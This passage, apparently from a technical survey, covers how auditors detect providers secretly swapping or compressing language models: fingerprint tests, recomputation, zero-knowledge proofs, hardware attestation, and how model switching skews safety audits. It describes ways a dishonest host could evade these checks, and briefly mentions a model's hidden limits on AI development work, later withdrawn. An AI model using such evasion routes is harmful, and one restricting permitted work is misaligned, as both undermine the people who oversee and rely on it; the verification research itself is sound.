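Fang and colleagues' method, KBF ("knowledge boundary as fingerprint"), uses factual questions instead. Nearly every model answers questions about the most common facts correctly, so those questions don't distinguish one model from another. On very obscure facts, a model tends to give a different answer each time. Between these extremes, a model answers some questions consistently, sometimes with the same wrong answer, while other models answer them differently.

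The auditor asks the genuine model for questions about obscure numerical facts, puts each question to it several times, and keeps those it answers consistently. The answers needn't be correct, because the test measures agreement with the genuine model. Even on these questions, the genuine model's answers sometimes vary, so the auditor measures its mismatch rate and takes a cautious upper estimate. The auditor then puts the same questions to the service and counts the mismatches. The service fails if a model with the estimated rate would produce at least that many mismatches less than 5% of the time.

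For the four models that Fang and colleagues examined most closely, the genuine model repeated its recorded answers 84–93% of the time, and other models matched them 44–79% of the time. KBF detected all 155 complete substitutions that would make economic sense for a reseller, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials without substitution. It also raised none in 30 trials with different system prompts, temperatures and added documents, while the MMD test flagged the genuine model in 29 of those 30. KBF is less useful for detecting degradation, because all nine compressed copies passed its standard test.

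Dilution was harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF reached 95% detection once the service switched 15–34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes closer in quality to the genuine model, the threshold was 22–55% of requests.

A mismatch rate alone also isn't enough to determine what fraction of requests a service is switching. On one platform, Claude Opus 4.6 had a mismatch rate of 19.7%, compared with 4.3% when the genuine model was tested against itself. The service might have sent every request to a closely related model, or perhaps a third of them to a very different one. Changed instructions could also have contributed. When the substitute is unknown, Fang and colleagues therefore report a range of fractions, one for each candidate substitute. The range is meaningful only if the real substitute is among them.

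Across eleven platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of which were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Seven platforms offered both models at a lower and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five of the seven and the more expensive version on one. This is consistent with some resellers switching models to save money, though the test can't establish the cause.

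Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, adapted the idea to newer models. They chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss, asked each one five times, and compared the accuracy of the two sets of answers. They then mixed real answers from different models to see how much dilution the test could detect:

| Genuine model | Substitute | 10% switched | 25% switched | 50% switched | All switched |
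|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, could answer a quarter of the requests for Astra with almost no risk of detection. Even these detection figures are optimistic, because the researchers selected the questions using the same substitute answers they later mixed in.

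Wu and colleagues also tested 20 third-party services and repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Of the 35 service-model combinations they retested, seven gained or lost a flag. One service's answers under the name GPT-6 Astra were 24 percentage points less accurate than OpenAI's in the first round but only 3 points less accurate in the second. Another service's answers went from slightly more accurate than OpenAI's to 25 points less accurate. Changes that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Intermittent model switching would produce them, but so would a change to the service's instructions or reasoning settings. In either case, a single audit would have given a misleading picture of the service.

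### Handoffs in the middle of a conversation

A service can also switch models partway through a conversation. Tian studied the case of a reseller that answers the first four turns with the genuine model and the rest with a cheaper one. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, so later turns cost more. In his eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching them would cut the reseller's bill by 52–61%.

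A switch partway through a conversation is harder to detect than a full substitution because the second model imitates the first. Tian trained a classifier to recognise 11 models by their writing and set it to reject roughly 5% of genuine replies. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had written the whole conversation, the classifier detected 97% of the time that the fifth reply wasn't from Claude Sonnet 5.5. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet after the fourth turn, the rate fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

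The size of the effect depends on the model being imitated. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first four turns, detection of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%.

To find the cause, Tian changed the earlier replies but kept the user's latest message the same. When a second model took over a conversation, the classifier's log-odds for the first model rose by 6.5 on average, multiplying the odds by several hundred. Having another model paraphrase the earlier replies removed between two-fifths and two-thirds of this shift. When the earlier replies were rewritten in the style of a third model, the new reply moved towards that model. The second model was therefore picking up the style of the earlier replies. It copied little of their text, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences also appeared in them.

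Training the classifier on examples of handoffs raised detection of DeepSeek from 72% to 83%, but detection of MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data, stayed at 55%.

Honest handoffs probably have the same effect. If Opus takes over from Fable after a refusal and the pipeline doesn't save the metadata, an analyst who infers each turn's author from its style could easily credit Fable with some of Opus's answers.

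The earlier model can affect the quality of later answers too. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues switched models for only the final turn of a conversation. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 0.04 lower after taking over from GPT-5-nano than when it had handled the whole conversation, while GPT-5-nano scored about 0.04 higher after taking over from Gemini 3. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), Choi, Hwang and colleagues found that a model that inherited another model's history in shopping and travel-planning tasks began to reason more like that earlier model. An answer given after a handoff is therefore not reliable evidence of how either model behaves on its own.

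### Why honest models fail in long conversations

An auditor can avoid the imitation problem by interrupting the conversation with a test question, such as a request for a random number. In Tian's experiments, these questions exposed every substitute, including those that had taken over partway through. But they also led to false accusations, because a long conversation changes the genuine model's answers too.

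When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 3 in 94% of cases in a fresh conversation but 7 in 77% of cases in a long one. An auditor who compared long conversations with a reference sample from fresh ones would have flagged the genuine Gemma every time. The same procedure flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations. The MMD test was worse, flagging each of the nine models Tian tried in at least 55% of repetitions.

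Knowledge-boundary questions worked better. Tian's simplified version of KBF flagged 3% of honest long conversations and caught 97% of substitutes after a handoff. But the approach doesn't suit every model. OLMo-3.1-32B, another open-weight model, consistently answered only six of the facts it proposed, too few for a test.

### Comparing replies to the same history

Tian's solution, LINEUP, compares the service's reply at each audited turn with reference replies to the same history. The auditor gets the reference replies by sending the conversation so far to the developer's official API several times. This history includes everything the service has already written, so any influence it has affects all the replies equally. The service receives only ordinary conversation turns, so it has no special test question to recognise.

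Suppose the auditor collects four official replies and uses a classifier to rank all five by how much they resemble the genuine model's writing. As in the rank-based test, an honest service's reply is equally likely to finish in any of the five places, even if the classifier is poor. LINEUP converts the place into a number between 0 and 1:

*u* = (*r* + *V*) / (*m* + 1)

Here *m* is the number of official replies, *r* is how many of them rank below the service's reply, and *V* is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads the five possible ranks evenly over the whole range. A small *u* is evidence of switching.

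One turn with four official replies can't provide enough evidence to detect a substitute reliably. An honest reply ranks last among the five one time in five, so last place gives a *u* somewhere between 0 and 0.2, which falls below the usual 5% threshold only a quarter of the time. Even a substitute that always ranked last would therefore go undetected 75% of the time. In general, a test on a single turn with *m* official replies can detect at most a fraction (*m* + 1) × 0.05 of substitutes, so the auditor would need 19 official replies to remove the limit.

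Combining several turns is more practical. An honest reply finishes last four times in a row only once in 625 conversations. LINEUP adds up the evidence from *k* turns with a formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

*F* = −2 Σ ln *u*ₜ

For an honest service, *F* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, which gives a threshold of 5.99 for one turn and 15.5 for four. If the service's reply finishes last and *V* is 0.5, then *u* is 0.1 and the turn adds 4.6 to *F*. One such turn isn't enough to flag the service, but four add up to 18.4, which is above the threshold of 15.5.

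Tian tested LINEUP on Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with three substitutes for each. After four turns with four official replies per turn, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of conversations without a substitute and caught 81% of those with one. The detection rate ranged from 57% for MiniMax replacing Sol to 97% for DeepSeek or Luna replacing Sol. The 16 official replies needed for each four-turn audit cost about 45 cents for Sonnet and 12 cents for Sol.

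The choice of reference matters more than the ranking. Tian kept the same official replies but compared them using MMD and a neural network's numerical summary of each text. He caught every substitute, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

LINEUP also detects dilution, though it needs more data. Tian tested it on open-weight models with eight official replies per turn, switching each later turn at random. After eight turns, LINEUP caught about 79% of conversations in which half of the turns were switched, but only about 35% of those in which a quarter were.

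Tian recommends collecting the official replies at almost the same time as the service's, because providers change their models' configurations. In an earlier run, he collected them two to four days later, and LINEUP flagged three of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. That is weak evidence for a time effect, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag three or more of 24 about 12% of the time. Still, collecting the replies together is easy and removes one possible cause of error.

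### Using tool calls instead of text

Sometimes there is little text to test. A model working as an agent may respond only with a tool call, a structured instruction to the caller's software such as "create this calendar event". *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by which tools they call.

Their method presents the model with 20 situations, each offering several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendar tools for scheduling a meeting. The auditor shuffles the tools and gives them descriptions of similar length so that the choice reflects the model's own preferences. After presenting each situation 50 times, the auditor compares the share of times the service and the genuine model chose each tool. For simple choices like these, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between those shares, and a permutation test sets the threshold.

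AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models, as did two text-based tests, Gao and colleagues' MMD test and Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test. AgentProv made fewer errors when Wang, Zhao and colleagues added system prompts to genuine models. In 15 trials, it wrongly flagged the model once, compared with ten times for the MMD test and eight for the rank-based test. A system prompt of a single space made the MMD test flag three of five models. AgentProv compares models by their choice of tools, which is more stable than their wording. The trials used only five very small models, so the exact error rates may not apply to larger ones.

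The researchers also checked nine endpoints on OpenRouter. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and the MMD test accepted one. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right. However, five of the endpoints reported more input tokens than the researchers counted for the same request, which suggests that the host had added hidden instructions. AgentProv accepted four of those five, so hidden instructions may explain why the text-based tests rejected some of them.

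Services can interfere with tool calls too. Wu and colleagues found that four of their 20 services returned tool calls even though the request included an instruction not to use tools. A service that alters how tools work could make a genuine model fail AgentProv, just as a system prompt can make it fail a test of its text.

AgentProv is also weak at detecting switches that affect only some requests. When GPT-4o-mini stood in for GPT-4o, the test caught the switch if GPT-4o-mini answered at least 60% of requests but missed it at 50%. When GPT-5.4-mini stood in for GPT-5.4, it caught the switch at 70% but missed it at 60%. The test pools all the choices before comparing them, so the genuine model's answers make the substitute's harder to detect.

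A longer task provides more behaviour to examine. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identify the model behind a coding agent by whether it checks its changes, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the specification contradicts the tests. They picked the right model out of 24 known ones 91–99% of the time, depending on the software that ran the agent. When the candidates included models they had no reference for, accuracy fell to about 80%. They treat mixed routing as a separate problem, so these figures apply to agents that use one model throughout. A coding task can involve dozens of requests, and if a service switches models for only some of them, the record of the agent's work mixes the behaviour of two models.

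## Proving from inside the serving system which model ran

An auditor who sees only a service's outputs can at best conclude that they probably came from the right model, and a lightly compressed copy often escapes detection. A cooperative provider can supply much stronger evidence by disclosing details of the computation, proving that the arithmetic was correct, or running the model on hardware that signs a statement of what it has loaded.

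The simplest check is to run the same request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the text, but the text often differs even when nobody has switched the model.

### Why the same request gives different text

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0. 32-bit numbers of that size are 8 apart, so −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000.

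Most rounding differences are far too small to change an answer. But if two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after that token may then be different too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always picked the most likely token.

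That experiment comes from a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they attribute most of the variation to changes in server load. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a caller's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. They also found that the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish, previously a common explanation, rarely matters in modern systems.

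The team wrote replacement routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 outputs were identical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the throughput loss at about 20%. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from similar routines in its V4 models, so the loss may depend mostly on how much engineering a company puts in.

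Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that special routines may not be necessary. Unmodified software on rented NVIDIA GPUs gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever five things stayed the same:

- the GPU model
- the weights, in the format the provider actually runs
- the software versions
- the way the provider splits the model across several GPUs
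- the batch size

The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference, except in some models with integer-compressed weights, whose routines added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Software versions mattered a lot. Moving between two major versions of NVIDIA's libraries changed one model's internal values by 1–5%.

Only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment, so a provider could make its answers reproducible by recording one extra number for each step of the computation. The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary processor, and it reproduced the intermediate values of the small model Qwen3-4B exactly. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type.

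Requiring an exact match prevents a dishonest provider from passing off a small change as rounding error. The verifier also needs to check only a random sample. If 0.1% of a provider's records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that doing this many checks in a day would take three server processors, or at least 30 processors with the overhead of imitating a GPU.

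### Recomputing an answer within a tolerance

A verifier who doesn't know the batch size, or who runs different software, has to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues keep that tolerance narrow by also reproducing the model's random choices. These choices aren't truly random, since the software generates them from a starting number called a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can therefore generate the same random numbers. Their method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

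1. The provider states the model, precision, sampling settings and seed, and returns the answer as usual.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer into a trusted copy of the model. The text already exists, so the copy can process many tokens at once, typically with three to five times the throughput of writing them.
3. At each position, the verifier takes the model's score *ℓ*ᵢ for every possible token *i* and adds the random number *g*ᵢ from the seed, multiplied by the temperature *T*. The token with the highest total is the one the provider should have returned.
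4. If the provider returned a different token *c*, the verifier measures how far it fell short:

*δ* = maxᵢ(*ℓ*ᵢ + *T g*ᵢ) − (*ℓ*_c + *T g*_c)

5. The verifier averages *δ* over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

Suppose "blue" has the highest total, 5.25, and the provider returned "red", with 5.20. The gap of 0.05 could easily come from rounding. If the provider had returned "green", with 2.25, the gap of 3 would be very unlikely to come from rounding.

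In the experiments, honest providers and verifiers chose the same token more than 98% of the time. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies from the genuine model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can still check how likely the genuine model was to write each token. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its tokens were, on average, as likely as the genuine model's. The same adjustment didn't defeat Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed.

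Setting the tolerance still requires a judgement about which differences are acceptable. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching between two standard inference programs caused about as much deviation as the 8-bit working memory did. The researchers left the more divergent program out of their main definition of honest behaviour. Even without it, their standard test could no longer reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when they accepted results from several GPU set-ups.

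A provider can make detection faster by also sending some of the model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. An earlier method, TOPLOC, sends the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer in a compact form. Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the full list of activations *a* by a random matrix *P* that the provider and verifier both know, which gives a much shorter list, *f* = *Pa*. The verifier computes the same list on a trusted copy of the model and measures the distance between the two lists. This method detected 4-bit copies from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than existing methods for the same accuracy.

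Token-DiFR often has to combine many answers, so if a pipeline switches models on only a few requests, it may classify a batch correctly without identifying which answers came from a different model. Activation-DiFR can check a single short answer.

However, activations don't show how the provider chose the tokens. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug, unnoticed for weeks, had sometimes kept its models from choosing the most likely token, which put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. If the rest of the computation was correct, the activations would have looked normal, but Token-DiFR is designed to catch this sort of fault.

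A dishonest provider could also write an answer with a cheap model and then run the finished text through the genuine one to get valid activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to cheat, because the provider still pays to run the genuine model. But by their figures, processing finished text can be three to five times as efficient as writing it. If the cheap model costs little, the provider might still save more than half the cost of writing the answer with the genuine model.

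Recomputation requires the model's weights, so customers can use it for open-weight models but not for Claude or GPT-6. For those, the developer could check its own servers or give an outside auditor access. At nonzero temperatures, the provider also has to let callers set the random seed and disclose how it uses that seed. Temperature zero needs no seed, so anyone with the weights can spot-check a host today, but a dishonest host could serve the genuine model at temperature zero and a different one at other settings.

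Networks in which strangers contribute computing power have a similar problem, because no participant can assume that the others are honest. *VeriLLM*, by Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), proposes a protocol that makes model outputs in such networks publicly verifiable.

### Proving the arithmetic without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a particular set of weights turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string tied to those exact weights as a hash is tied to a file's exact contents. For each request, it runs the model, translates the calculation into equations, and produces a proof that the equations hold. According to the company Lagrange, the verifier needs the input, the output, the commitment and some verification keys. The verifier doesn't need the weights or a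 GPU.

Such a proof takes much longer to produce than to check. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with verification taking 1 to 3.7 seconds. At those speeds, proving a 500-token answer would take about three minutes for GPT-2 and six for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. GPT-2 has 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

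In August 2026 Attestable announced a much faster system. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports the company's figure of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU. If this speed includes all the proving time, it would make proofs practical for many uses. But Attestable hadn't published the total proving time, named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the benchmark. Its system also converts the model's main multiplications to 8-bit integers, so customers would have to accept a compressed copy of the model.

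A provider can also reduce the work by proving only part of the calculation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide the model into chunks and commit to the values that pass between them before a random draw decides which chunks the provider must prove. The provider must always prove the first and last chunks because they connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

A test of this method on Llama-2-70B divided the model into 163 chunks and used sequences of at most eight tokens. Running the model in the integer arithmetic that the proof requires took 13.5 hours. Proving five chunks then took 21 minutes, and verifying the proof took 46 seconds.

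Checking three random chunks out of 161 gives only a 1.9% chance of selecting a single faked chunk, but faking one chunk would save a provider little money. If the provider skipped the work in 80 chunks, the chance of catching it would be about 87%. The check is therefore much better at detecting an attempt to save computing costs than a small, targeted change to an answer.

The draw also has to be outside the provider's control. If the provider can calculate in advance which chunks will be selected, it can keep changing its commitments until no false chunk is selected. In Lim and Yong's test on GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

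A valid proof can describe a different configuration from the one that normally serves customers. Lim and Yong compared the integer and ordinary versions of TinyLlama, a small model, at 334,705 positions in a text. The two versions had the same top choice of token only about 85% of the time. A provider could serve the ordinary model and later prove a rerun on the integer version, but that proof wouldn't establish how the provider had produced the original answer.

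With a proprietary model, a commitment fixes a set of weights but doesn't show that they belong to the advertised model. Lim and Yong cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to secret weights that take very little computation to run. The provider's proofs are all valid, but the customer isn't getting the large model they paid for. If the proofs still matched the same commitment a month later, they would show that the weights hadn't changed, which is useful evidence about drift even if the weights' origin is unknown.

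Other researchers have tried to reduce the overhead of verification. *IMMACULATE*, by Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), audits a small fraction of requests for model substitution, excessive compression and overbilling. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that mechanisms designed to protect privacy can also make verification possible with little overhead. The method in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, by Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), lets a client outsource Llama-2-70B inference and verify the results with 179 MB of local storage, compared with the 140 GB needed to run the model.

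### Having the hardware attest to the software

Hardware attestation uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It does not require repeating or proving the calculation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues call this the most robust defence against substitution. A provider can evade tests of its outputs by recognising the tests or by switching models for only some requests, but neither changes what the hardware measures. Customers have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider.

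Cai and colleagues describe how to build such a service:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine in the protected environment and connects it to a GPU with similar protection.
2. The hardware computes hashes of the core operating system and its start-up settings. The start-up code checks the disk that holds the inference program, and the program checks the hash of the weights.
3. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one inside the protected environment.
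4. The hardware produces a report of its measurements, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
5. The caller checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values, and confirms that the program's public key belongs to the measured environment.

The inference program has to be open source so that outsiders can work out what its measurement should be, but the weights can stay secret. If a proprietary model's name always comes with the same hash, callers know the weights haven't changed, even though they can't inspect them. The hash would identify a hosted model much as a content hash identifies an ordinary file, a comparison Ristea and Mavroudis also make.

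The slowdown from protection is modest. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced throughput by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, it reduced throughput by about 15%. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports less than 1% extra latency for a larger model, Qwen-32B, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

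### Connecting the attestation to the answer

Suppose a provider has 100 servers and only one is attested. The provider shows that server's report to every customer but sends most requests to a cheaper model on the other 99. The report's signature is valid and its hashes are correct, but it doesn't show which model produced most of the answers, because those requests never reached the attested server.

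One solution is to encrypt each request with the attested environment's public key. Other servers can't read the request, and the caller can check that the reply came through the same protected exchange. Ordinary web encryption is not enough if it ends at a gateway or load balancer, which could then forward the decrypted request anywhere.

Encryption can convince the caller, but it doesn't necessarily produce evidence for anyone else. In many such systems the caller holds the key that protects the reply, and so could have made up the reply. A regulator or another laboratory needs a signature that the caller couldn't have forged. The attested program could sign

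*σ* = Sign(H(request), H(response), H(weights), nonce)

where H is a hash and the nonce is a random number that the caller chose for this request. Without the request's hash, a provider could present a genuine answer to one prompt as the answer to another. The nonce stops it from replaying an old answer when it recognises a test question.

If a gateway adds instructions or translates the request into another format, the signed request no longer matches the one the caller sent. The mismatch reveals a hidden change, but it also causes false alarms about honest gateways unless they pass back the exact request they sent. A dishonest gateway can delete the signature, so a pipeline that relies on signatures has to reject unsigned answers.

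Signed attestation could also help link a safety test to the model the public uses. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, runs the benchmarks in a trusted execution environment. Users can then check that the model they are talking to passed, and neither the developer nor the auditor has to reveal confidential data to the other.

### Which switches each method catches

| | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation with signed responses |
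|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | Yes, given enough tokens | Yes, if the commitment belongs to the right model | Yes, if the measurements cover the weights |
| Lower precision | Yes, but small changes can take thousands of tokens | Yes, compared with the version in the commitment | Only if the measurements cover the launch settings |
| A hidden system prompt | Usually, as an unexplained mismatch | Yes, if the proof covers the whole input | Only if the measurements or the signature cover it |
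| Routing to another server or model | Yes, for the answers checked | Yes, for the answers with full proofs | Yes, if the signature names the weights used |
| Who must be trusted | Whoever holds the reference weights and sets the tolerance | Whoever registered the commitment, and the designers and operators of the proof system's set-up | The chip manufacturer, and whoever wrote and approved the measured code |

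Attestation can miss a change in a model's numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues compressed two of their models to 4 bits by changing one launch setting in the inference program. This would have left the weight files on disk, and therefore their hashes, unchanged. A degraded model could then pass as genuine if the attestation report covers the files but not the launch settings.

If a measured program contains a router or a fallback rule, the attestation identifies the program but not which of its models answered. The signature therefore has to identify the weights used for each response.

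An honest provider can fail both recomputation and proof checks if it uses a hidden system prompt, because a verifier who replays only the caller's prompt will get different results. The provider could show the system prompt to an auditor in confidence, or commit to it and prove that it used the same one each time.

Physical access is a particular problem for attestation. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100's protection covers. Such attacks are difficult for a remote hacker, but the provider may own the building that houses the machine. Ristea and Mavroudis also warn that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure.

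Proofs don't require trust in a chip manufacturer, but some proof systems, including the one Lim and Yong used, start from secret numbers that somebody has to destroy. Anyone who kept those numbers might be able to forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated theirs locally for testing, but a real service would need a set-up procedure that outsiders could verify.

### What providers offer in late 2026

Among the deployments described here, attestation is the only one of the three methods that major companies offer as part of a commercial language-model service. One of the best-documented examples is Model Vault Encrypted, from the AI developer Cohere. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that software on the customer's side checks measurements of the server before sending any data, including its firmware, operating system kernel, inference software and GPU configuration, and refuses to connect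 if any measurement is wrong. It encrypts each request to a key from the attested environment, and every response comes with an attestation certificate.

Cohere publishes the code and a way to rebuild it, so an outsider can check that the expected measurements match the source code. However, Cohere's list of measurements includes the "inference workload" but doesn't list the weights separately, so it's unclear whether the measurements identify the model. A customer who wants evidence of which model ran should check that the approved measurements cover the weight files and that the certificate is tied to the specific request and answer.

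According to Cohere's *Supported models*, encrypted vaults run only in the United States so far, and each model uses a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. At 16-bit precision, 80 GB holds at most 40 billion weights, so the largest open-weight models wouldn't fit without heavy compression.

Attested models are also available through a gateway. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* describes open-weight models that the company runs on protected GPUs and sells through OpenRouter. To rely on the attestation, a customer still has to check it and make sure that OpenRouter sends the request to Phala.

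Many of these services exist mainly to protect privacy. Bednar (2026) writes in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that somebody bound by a confidentiality agreement can't rely on a provider's "pinky promise" not to keep logs. Verifying privacy and verifying model identity use the same hardware but need different checks, because a private server could still be running the wrong model.

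According to noze, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after the server's measurements match Google's internal reference values. This helps Google keep altered machines out of the service, but outsiders who don't have those values can't use the check to identify the model. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design that releases decryption keys only to correctly measured machines, which Anthropic described as an early sketch. Callers of Anthropic's ordinary API still have no public way to check whether the `model` field matches the weights.

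Zero-knowledge proofs are in use for smaller models. Lagrange Labs has released DeepProve as open source and reports more than 12 million proofs. DeepProve's examples include GPT-2, Gemma 3 and image models. Support for Llama-class models was still in development at release.

Cyntrisec's *EphemeralML*, an open-source project that produces a receipt for every response, is probably the closest match to the signed record that an audit needs. The receipt contains the model's identity, hashes of the data and the hardware attestation, and anyone can verify it offline. Cyntrisec has tested the project on Amazon's and Google's clouds but lists no outside implementations of the receipt format. It also says the project lacks a way to link the receipts from a multi-step pipeline. In an audit with a target, an auditor and a judge, each answer could therefore have a valid receipt without any proof that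 the judge scored the answer the target gave.

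## How switching distorts an automated audit

The main result of the example 1,000-prompt audit is the share of the 400 dangerous prompts that the target complies with. Suppose the requested model's true rate is 20%, or 80 prompts. If another model takes over as target, judge or auditor, the audit can report a very different rate for the requested model.

### A switched target

Suppose the fallback is a more cautious model that complies with only 2% of dangerous prompts. If a fraction *d* of the dangerous prompts reaches the fallback, the audit will on average report a rate of

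(1 − *d*) × 20% + *d* × 2%

During an outage, a gateway might send 28% of all requests to the fallback, whatever they contain. About 112 of the dangerous prompts would then reach the fallback and 288 would reach the requested model, so the audit would report about 15%.

A safety classifier that switches the same share of traffic distorts the result much more. If it switches 280 of the dangerous prompts and none of the harmless ones, it still switches 28% of all requests, but *d* is now 70%. The requested model complies with 24 of the 120 dangerous prompts it receives, and the fallback complies with about 6 of its 280, so the audit reports a compliance rate of 7.4%. A provider's overall fallback rate is a poor guide to the error in a safety audit, because ordinary traffic contains few of the dangerous prompts the audit depends on.

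With 400 dangerous prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval around 7.4% runs from about 5% to 10%, which already excludes the true rate. Running ten times as many prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure, without revealing the problem.

The error can also reverse a comparison between models. A rival model that has no classifier and complies 10% of the time would look more dangerous than the requested model, even though it is half as likely to comply.

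In this example the target answers each prompt once. If each turn of a 30-turn Petri conversation has an independent 1% chance of a switch, about 26% of these conversations will contain at least one switch. The formula above doesn't apply to them because of the handoff effects that *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* measured.

### Why dropping the diverted prompts doesn't help

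If the log names the served model for every answer, the auditor can discard the fallback's answers and calculate the rate from the rest. This works after the outage because the gateway rerouted prompts regardless of their content. The remaining 288 prompts are therefore a fair sample, and the requested model should comply with about 20% of them.

It doesn't work after the classifier, which chose the prompts to divert by reading them. The figure of 7.4% assumed that the requested model would comply equally often with the diverted prompts and the others, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Here are two other possibilities, both with a true rate of 20%:

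- The classifier catches the crudest requests, most of which the requested model would have refused anyway. The model would have complied with 28 of the 280 diverted prompts, and it complies with 52 of the remaining 120. Dropping the diverted prompts gives a rate of 43%.
- The classifier catches technical requests that the requested model tends to treat as legitimate. The model would have complied with 70 of the 280 diverted prompts, and it complies with 10 of the remaining 120. Dropping the diverted prompts gives a rate of 8%.

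If an audit sends 400 prompts and 280 are diverted to another model, the auditor sees the requested model's answers to only 120. If the requested model complied with 24 of those, its compliance rate over all 400 could be anywhere from 6%, if it would have refused every diverted prompt, to 76%, if it would have complied with every one.

To narrow that range, the auditor needs the requested model's answers to the diverted prompts. A vetted partner with access to Claude Mythos 5 could send it those prompts to get some idea of how Fable 5's weights respond. Everyone else has to report the range or limit the claim to prompts the classifier lets through. Even that requires a list of the diverted prompts. Under Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work, which Anthropic withdrew, every answer would have had the right model name and the auditor would have had no such list.

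### When 7.4% is the right answer

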